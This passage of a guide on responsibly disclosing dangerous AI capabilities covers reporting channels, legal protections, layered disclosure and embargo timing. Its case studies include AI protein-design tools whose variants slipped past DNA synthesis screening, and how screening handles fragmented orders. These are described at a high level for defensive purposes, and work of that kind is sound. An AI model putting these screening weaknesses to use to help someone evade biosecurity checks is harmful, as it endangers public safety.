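In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, signed an agreement to share information about risks from advanced AI. The members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern", which makes it one of the few channels that explicitly include capabilities. It began with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and advanced cyber threats.

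This partly solves the problem of several developers reaching the same dangerous capability. If one company discovers that its model can do something dangerous, the others can test for it before they release theirs. Kolt and colleagues proposed much the same exchange. But the agreement is between companies, so an outsider has to persuade one of them to pass the finding on. A finder who has already written to a member can ask it to do this and to say whether it has. Companies that have not signed have to be told separately, including Moonshot, whose open weights caused such difficulty in July.

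Competition law may also make companies cautious, because rivals that discuss what their products can do and agree to delay one might appear to be forming a cartel. Latta, a Republican congressman from Ohio, has proposed an amendment that would exempt good-faith exchanges about AI security risks from antitrust law. The exemption would also cover companies that coordinate to delay or limit a model to reduce those risks, on conditions that include giving written notice first. The proposal is not law. Its provision on coordination would be the more controversial one, because customers could have to wait for a product based on claims by companies that benefit from the delay.

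The UK's AI Security Institute tests models for dangerous capabilities, usually with the developer's cooperation and often before release. It has much more money than CAISI and a good record of technical work on cyber and biological risks. It is not a regulator, so it can't compel a company to hand over a model or withdraw one. It does not appear to run a public channel for reporting capabilities like the one CISA runs for vulnerabilities. An outsider can write to its staff, and a careful letter with test results may well interest them, but the institute doesn't promise a reply or commit to a deadline.

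### Whether reporting is legally safe

A finder may know where to report and still be unable to do so, because the evidence came from work that broke a contract or a law. Executive Order 14409 directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers illegally. Testing a model through an ordinary account is different, but giving an AI agent a target on the internet to see what it can do can come close to an illegal break-in. A finder who wants to demonstrate a hacking capability should use a closed network that they own.

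In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that prosecutors should not charge people under the main anti-hacking law for good-faith security research. The policy concerns people who look for security flaws, so it is unclear how far it would cover someone who measures a capability. It also doesn't stop a company from suing a researcher or closing their account.

Companies have had more protection under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields them from liability when they share cyber threat information with the government or one another. In its alert, Wiley advised companies to check whether their work with Gold Eagle qualified and warned that the act would expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it. Anyone relying on the act needs to confirm that it is in force. Even if it is, evidence about a model's general competence may not count as cyber threat information.

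Under SB 53, a developer's employees are in a better position to report than outsiders. The law protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they tell the attorney general or a federal authority that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. The danger need not have caused harm, so these employees can report a dangerous capability, which the incident portal doesn't provide for. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the danger doesn't have to involve a clear violation of the law.

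The institute adds that outside evaluators get none of this protection if a developer retaliates, even though they often see a model before release and may have signed a non-disclosure agreement. An evaluator can address this before the work starts by asking for a contract clause that permits reports of serious danger to named authorities. A developer that wants credible evaluations should find it hard to refuse.

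The EU's AI Office has run a confidential reporting tool since November 2025. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has also applied to breaches of the AI Act, and it protects contractors and the self-employed as well as employees. But the directive protects people who report a breach. If a developer has assessed a dangerous capability, told the AI Office and taken reasonable precautions, there may be no breach to report. A university researcher with no working relationship with the developer generally falls outside the directive.

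For most outsiders, protection therefore depends on what the developer has promised. In July 2026, CISA, the NSA and agencies from Britain, Japan and the Netherlands published a guide, *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026). According to CPO Magazine, it recommends a "safe harbor" policy assuring good-faith researchers that they will not face action under hacking laws, but the recommendation is not binding. Companies usually write these promises for vulnerabilities, so a finder who plans to test for a capability should ask the developer for written permission that specifies the work. If the developer refuses, the finder should talk to a lawyer before running the tests, because a report to any of these offices will also record how the finder got the evidence.

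## What to send, what to withhold and when to publish

After choosing a recipient, a finder has to decide how much to send. Few recipients need the complete file, and someone could steal any extra copy or forward it by mistake.

### Four layers of a finding

Most findings have four layers, which the finder can release separately:

- Existence: a model can do something dangerous, or a method works.
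- Evidence: what the finder tested, how often it worked, what it cost, and how it compared with a person working without the model.
- Method: the prompts, settings, software and reasoning that produced the result.
- Artefact: attack code, a list of toxic molecules, an altered model, or anything else that somebody could use as it stands.

Each layer down the list usually saves an attacker more work. Someone who hears that a model can write attacks on browsers still has to get the model and learn to use it, while someone with the finished code only has to run it. Attackers can sometimes infer something about the method from very exact evidence, so a finder who reports the cost and number of steps for each attempt may want to round the figures.

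The table gives a starting point for deciding who needs what.

| Recipient | Existence | Evidence | Method | Artefact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it has to reproduce the result or repair a safeguard | Rarely |
| The maintainer of software in which a model found a flaw | Optional | For that flaw only | Steps that trigger the flaw | A minimal test case |
| A government testing team | Yes | Yes | Once it agrees to repeat the test and can receive the details securely | Seldom |
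| Other developers | Yes | In summary | Preferably a test they can run on their own models | No |
| Defenders such as utilities, health agencies and DNA companies | Yes | Whatever they need to prepare | Only what their defence has to recognise | Occasionally, as samples for testing the defence |
| The public | Usually | In summary, with its limits | Later or never | No |

A software maintainer can fix a crash with a test case, without knowing anything about the model that found it. But when the finding is a dangerous capability, most people can act if they know it exists and have the evidence, and hardly anyone needs the artefact.

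### What goes into the report

The designers of Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities (CDDC) listed what a report to their coordinator should contain:

- the name and address of the model's developer, or of the evaluator if it is a separate organisation
- the model's identity, ideally in a standard form
- a label showing how sensitive the information is
- all tests for dual-use capabilities during training and before release, with their results, their scope and who took part
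- the developer's current and planned protective measures, including its plans for responding to an incident
- the computing power used in training, including the time, the number and type of chips, how they were connected, where they were and who provided them

An outsider can supply the first three items and the results of their own tests. Most of the rest is known only to the developer, and the outsider should leave those entries blank instead of guessing.

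Nearly everything on the list concerns whether the capability exists and the evidence for it. The list omits the steps for reproducing the result, which seems right for a first report, though the working group would need them later to test the claim. CDDC's designers also thought that some items, such as the testers' personal details, could stay with the coordinator or the lead agency.

Recipients will probably also ask how many attempts failed and how many succeeded, what a person achieved without the model, and who else already knows. A finder can save a round of messages by answering these questions up front. It also helps to say which layers the finder is holding back and what would persuade them to release more. A sensitivity label such as "for the biosecurity team only, do not forward" is more useful than "confidential" because it specifies how to handle the document.

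### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more

Someone who reports a finding privately still has to decide what to tell everyone else. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out a way to judge whether publishing research will cause more misuse than it prevents.

Shevlane and Dafoe ask two main questions about attackers. The first is whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by working it out or hearing it from each other. The second is whether they could use it, given their skills and whatever else the attack requires. Publication matters most to people in what the paper calls a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it.

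Defenders, too, may already know about the problem or be unable to use the details. How much disclosure helps them also depends on how many more people would start working on a defence, whether an effective defence is possible, and how hard it would be to get it to everyone who needs it.

Withholding part of the work changes whom the publication helps. A scientific insight helps experts who had nearly reached it themselves. Code helps people with less skill, since an expert could rebuild it from the paper, and trained weights help people who could not afford to train the model. A team that publishes its method but withholds its code therefore hinders beginners much more than a well-funded laboratory.

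This framework favors disclosing software flaws. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many users get it automatically. Flaws are also plentiful and fairly easy to find, so attackers may well discover one without help. Attackers now exploit flaws sooner after a patch is released than they did in 2020, but defenders can still protect themselves by installing it.

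Other fields can be less accepting of such publications than computer security. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and wrote that the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. People in his field expected such publications, but locksmiths, who would have had to change locks all over the world, accused him of being irresponsible.

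A capability can resemble either case, depending on whether defenders can use the details. If a model is good at finding software flaws, defenders can use the same method to search their own code. If a model can coach a beginner through dangerous virology, health agencies benefit from knowing that more people may attempt such work, but the prompts that brought out the coaching would not help anyone make a vaccine. Shevlane and Dafoe make the same point about nuclear weapons, where a blueprint for a centrifuge "does not help one build a better defensive bunker". The beginner, however, could use the prompts and would not have found them alone.

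Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases. Their main reason was that AI misuse often exploits social habits, which are on average harder to fix than software, though they expected some defence to exist in many cases. In one of their examples, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and people cannot easily stop trusting voices. Their framework is a set of questions without weights, so two careful people could give the same answers and still disagree about whether to publish. It also leaves out the benefits of openness beyond security, such as scientific progress.

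Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the common excuse that publication does no harm because another team will soon publish the same thing. They would have researchers ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. That is sensible as a general rule, since otherwise every team could publish on the grounds that every other team was about to. But a finder deciding how long to wait does need to know whether a rival is close, because a secret that will last two weeks gives defenders very little time.

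### Protein design and DNA orders

The best-documented attempt to handle a finding in layers comes from biology. Companies that make DNA to order use software to compare each order with known dangerous sequences. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere wanted to know whether AI protein-design tools could defeat this check. These tools can rewrite a protein's sequence so that it looks unfamiliar, though the protein may still fold and work the same way.

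*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science* on 2 October 2025, tested four commercial screening systems with more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins created using open-source AI, according to Heise's *Study*. Thousands got through, according to Microsoft's summary of the paper. The preprint by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, reports that not all of the systems could detect the variants reliably.

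After the makers of the screening software updated it, the systems caught an average of 97% of the variants most likely to work like the originals. The team used computers, not laboratory tests, to judge which variants were likely to work, so the figure needs to be read with some care. A 3% gap is also more serious than it sounds if someone can place many orders.

The people who could repair the screening software heard about the weakness long before the public did. *The Paraphrase Project* describes the team as working with four commercial DNA synthesis companies to test the screening and develop the patches. Suppliers deployed the patches during the project, so the companies had already reduced the weakness by the time readers of *Science* learned of it. The embargo therefore seems to have depended on the deployment of better software rather than a fixed number of days.

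#### Giving the data to some people and not others

Publication in a scientific journal normally means sharing data so that others can check the result, but here the data included sequences that a safety check had missed. While preparing the paper, the team designed a managed-access system with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, researchers apply to IBBIS by stating their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. The material is divided into tiers, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the most critical software.

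These tiers resemble the four layers. Anyone could read about the weakness and how well the updates worked, while the method and the artefacts went only to people the committee approved. IBBIS can refuse an applicant, but it can't take back data from someone who passes the review and later misuses it. Scientists at well-known institutions will also probably find it easier to prove they are legitimate. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, from a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommends setting tiers by risk and balancing security against equitable access.

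#### The part that nobody could patch

The owners of the screening software patched it. The design tools had no bug to patch because they were working as their makers intended, and people who had downloaded the open-source ones could keep using them. Better tools might also produce variants that the updated screening would miss.

In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), the team later tested how much protection the update gave against a customer who orders a gene in small pieces and joins them afterwards. The researchers cut 5,505 sequences into about 700,000 fragments of different lengths and used about 170,000 fragments of harmless proteins to check for false alarms. Two of the four updated systems reliably detected the dangerous material without further changes, even in pieces shorter than US guidance covered at the time. Of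 the other two, one missed fragments and the other raised too many false alarms, but alternative versions of both improved the results.

For now, the patched software seems to work against widely used design tools. A separate laboratory study with harmless proteins, which Wittmann and colleagues cite, suggested that it is hard to make a protein with current tools that keeps its function and differs enough to escape detection. But the software still compares sequences, so it will fail if design tools become able to make working proteins whose sequences look nothing like natural ones.

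*Beyond sequence similarity* proposes that screening should predict what a protein does instead of relying on sequence similarity, starting with toxins because they are the easiest case. Researchers have begun to build such systems, but as of July 2026 none was ready for companies to use. More researchers working on the problem might produce one, which a longer embargo on the 2025 paper would not have done, and most of them needed to hear that the problem existed.

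### The case for openness

Secrecy also does harm, often to people who had no say in it. The 2026 study of fragments identifies the four screening systems only by number. A DNA company that reads it learns that performance varies widely on short pieces, but not which product to buy. Several of the study's authors work for companies that make or use such software. Anonymity may have been a condition of their cooperation, and accepting it may have been the right decision, but customers would make better choices with the names.

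Similarly, a legislature can hardly require better screening based on a result that nobody may describe in public, and a company that opposes the rule can say the danger is imaginary. Publishing the evidence also allows contributions from people the finder would never have thought to invite.

Secrecy can also protect a developer from embarrassment. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that openness lets outsiders see what laboratories are doing, which is necessary for holding them accountable. One aim of Transluce's disclosure policy is to hold developers accountable, and Transluce may withhold advance notice from companies that retaliate against researchers or don't offer them legal protection.

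A finder can test a request for secrecy by asking what an attacker would do with the information. Publishing a safeguard's failure rate, or the date the company first heard about a problem, usually harms the company more than anyone else, so there is seldom a good reason to withhold either. An attacker could use the exact wording that defeats the safeguard, so there is more reason to withhold that.

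These arguments for openness mostly support disclosing that a capability exists and publishing the evidence for it. They are weakest for publishing artefacts, since buyers and legislators have no use for a working weapon. Whether to publish the method is harder to decide, because other scientists can't properly check a result without it.

### Proving a claim without publishing the method

In 2026 Google's quantum computing researchers tried a way around this problem after designing a more efficient attack on elliptic curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin and much else. The attack needs a quantum computer far larger than any that exists. But *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) estimated that fewer than 500,000 physical qubits (the basic units of such a machine) would be enough, about one-twentieth of earlier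 estimates.

Google's team had always published such designs in full. This time it feared giving attackers a blueprint, but it also thought owners of vulnerable systems would put off replacing them if they overestimated the resources an attack would need. Publishing only the estimate was also risky, because cryptocurrencies depend on public confidence and an alarming number that nobody could check might do harm even if it was wrong.

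The team used a zero-knowledge proof, which lets one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing why. It worked roughly like this:

1. The team wrote a program that takes a secret circuit, meaning the sequence of operations for the most expensive step of the attack. The program runs the circuit on about 9,000 inputs, checks the answers and counts the resources used.
2. It generated the inputs from the circuit's own data, so that it could not simply choose easy ones.
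3. It ran the program inside software that produces a mathematical proof of what the program did.
4. Anyone could then check the proof, and with it the limits on the circuit's size and cost, without seeing the circuit.

The proof covers only that one step. The computing resources needed for the whole attack follow from it by fairly standard reasoning, but the number of physical qubits also depends on assumptions about future hardware.

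Google published the existence of its finding and some unusually strong evidence for it, but withheld the method and the artefact. Babbush and Neven (2026) say in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that the company also engaged with the US government, and they urge other teams to follow the same approach. The paper justifies the secrecy by noting that security researchers already allow longer embargoes for problems that are hard to fix, such as those that require a new technical standard.

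#### How long the secret lasted

The first problem was with the proof. About two weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits published *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026). The company had found errors in Google's checking program and used them to forge a proof of an impossibly good circuit, one that supposedly needed none of the most resource-intensive operations. Google fixed the errors, and its own results were unaffected. But for those two weeks, a valid proof had shown only that somebody had either a good circuit or a way to exploit the errors. Trail of Bits could find them because Google had published the program, which is a fair argument for publishing the checking program even when the method stays secret.

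The secret lasted about two months. In June the French researcher André Schrottenloher published *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026), with full designs that need about the same resources as Google's. His smaller circuit used slightly more qubits than Google's (1,192 compared with 1,175) but about 11% fewer of the most resource-intensive operations.

More than 100 people, many of them using AI agents, went further in an open contest, posting each improvement for others to build on. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 26 July the best entry scored more than 50% below Google's circuit on a combined measure of size and number of operations. The contest's rules made the task somewhat easier, so the two scores are not strictly comparable. A version adapted to the full attack needed more operations, though still fewer than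 Google's. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation, one of the contest's organisers, also co-wrote Google's paper.

Craig Gidney, who found Google's original improvement, had not expected the secret to last the year. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) admits that the team's earlier papers contained the main ideas and that Schrottenloher had put them together. He sees three general drawbacks to announcing a result while hiding the method: the announcement draws attention to the problem, knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find, and everyone learns whom to threaten or rob for the method. He concluded, "We should just publish openly."

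The timing gives his second point some support. The most revealing of those earlier papers had been public for about four months before the announcement without anyone publishing a matching circuit, and one appeared two months after the announcement. This is a single case, and Schrottenloher might have found one without the announcement.

Gidney's conclusion fits this finding better than most because post-quantum replacements for elliptic curve cryptography already exist, and no attacker owns a machine that could run the circuits. Nobody has a comparable defense against a new toxin. Zero-knowledge proofs also work only for claims that a computer can check, such as the number of operations in a circuit. No program can confirm that a model's advice would enable a beginner to grow a virus. For that kind of finding, the nearest substitute is probably to have a trusted laboratory repeat the test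 in private and publish only its verdict.

### What ends an embargo when no patch is coming

An embargo usually ends with a fix or a deadline. When no fix is coming, the finder has to choose something else to wait for, and should do so before sending the first report, when nobody is asking for more time yet.

The simplest way to decide when to publish is to set a date. Transluce usually sets a 60-day limit for security vulnerabilities and extends it only by mutual agreement, when the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem. A set date stops a developer from delaying publication indefinitely, but if no one can fix the hazard, there is no particular reason to publish on the sixtieth day.

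Transluce's policy has an exception for information hazards, which allows it to withhold details that would mainly help malicious actors, such as specifics that enable someone to produce dangerous biological or chemical materials. The exception applies especially to open-weight models and "other systems where such flaws could not feasibly be patched". Transluce may also give developers more specific information than it gives the public. The public can therefore still learn that a model has a serious problem, while the dangerous details stay private with no set date for publishing them.

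The finder can also tie publication to useful progress by defenders, as apparently happened with DNA screening. The finder might agree to publish once the four largest companies have updated their software, or once a health agency has a test for the new threat. But defenders may never reach the milestone, perhaps because they are comfortable with the secrecy. To guard against this, the finder can add a review date, when defenders have to show what they have done and the finder decides again whether to publish.

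When someone else publishes part of a finding, the embargo ends only for that part. If a newspaper reports that a model can design toxins, the finder can stop denying it and still keep the designs private. Schrottenloher's paper left little to protect in Google's circuits. Writing a short statement in advance helps, because a finder who improvises under questioning may confirm details that the newspaper had only guessed at.

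Sometimes the public needs to know before any of this happens. If people are already being attacked, they need whatever will help them protect themselves, even if the explanation also teaches some attackers. The public also needs to know early when a company is selling a product with assurances the finder knows to be false, or when a government is about to make a decision that depends on the finding. In these cases too, it is usually enough to disclose that the capability exists and give the main evidence for it.

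Trail of Bits warns against treating a partial announcement as permanent, because defenders rely on technical details and a proof that a problem exists can't replace an eventual explanation. That is a good rule for anything people can patch, but researchers may have to withhold an artefact such as a list of poisons permanently.

### An illustrative calculation

The following figures are invented, and serve only to show how waiting can help and when it stops helping. Suppose a finder has privately told a group of defenders about a hazard, and that 10% of those still unprotected upgrade each week. Suppose also that each week there is a 2% chance that somebody else publishes the finding. If $u$ is the weekly upgrade rate and $q$ is the weekly chance of independent publication, then after $t$ weeks:

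$$\text{share protected} = 1-(1-u)^t \qquad \text{chance of being overtaken} = 1-(1-q)^t$$

| Weeks of silence | Protected, if 10% upgrade each week | Protected, if nobody can upgrade | Chance that somebody else has published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34% | 0% | 8% |
| 8 | 57% | 0% | 15% |
| 12 | 72% | 0% | 22% |

With upgrades under way, the first four weeks of silence protect 34% of the defenders, but weeks nine to twelve add only 15 percentage points. Each four-week period also raises the chance that the secret gets out by about seven points, so waiting longer protects fewer additional defenders for nearly the same added risk. At Transluce's limit of 60 days, about 59% would be protected, with a 16% chance that the secret was already out.

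The best publication date also depends on how much harm an attacker could do to the remaining defenders, which the calculation leaves out. The calculation also treats the rates of upgrading and independent publication as fixed, although the finder can change both. If a public warning that revealed only the hazard's existence doubled the upgrade rate to 20% a week, 59% of defenders would be protected in four weeks instead of 60 days. If the warning also set rivals searching, as Gidney would expect, and tripled the weekly chance of independent publication to 6%, the chance of someone else publishing first in those four weeks would be 22%. Whether the faster upgrades justify that risk depends on how dangerous the method is.

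The third column shows the case where there is no upgrade. After twelve weeks nobody is safer than on the first day, and the finder still has a 22% chance of being overtaken. Silence may delay an attack by someone who would have learned from the publication, and for a very dangerous method that delay is worthwhile. But waiting doesn't increase the number of people who are protected, so the finder has no reason to expect that publishing in week twelve will be safer than publishing in week one.

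In a real case close to this one, Babbush and colleagues estimate that up to 2.3 million bitcoin sit in dormant, vulnerable wallets, some of whose owners have lost their keys. Those owners can't move their coins to a safer system, however long anyone waits. News of the danger can still help, even without the circuit, because Bitcoin's users could agree on new rules for the coins and governments could decide who may legally recover them.

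The finder can consider separately whom it would help to disclose the hazard's existence, the method and the artefact. If knowing that the hazard exists might lead somebody to build a defence, buy a safer product or change a law, there is little to gain by withholding that for another month. If the method would help only attackers, it can stay under managed access with a review date and no promise to publish. Once nobody needs the artefact for testing, deleting it is usually safest.
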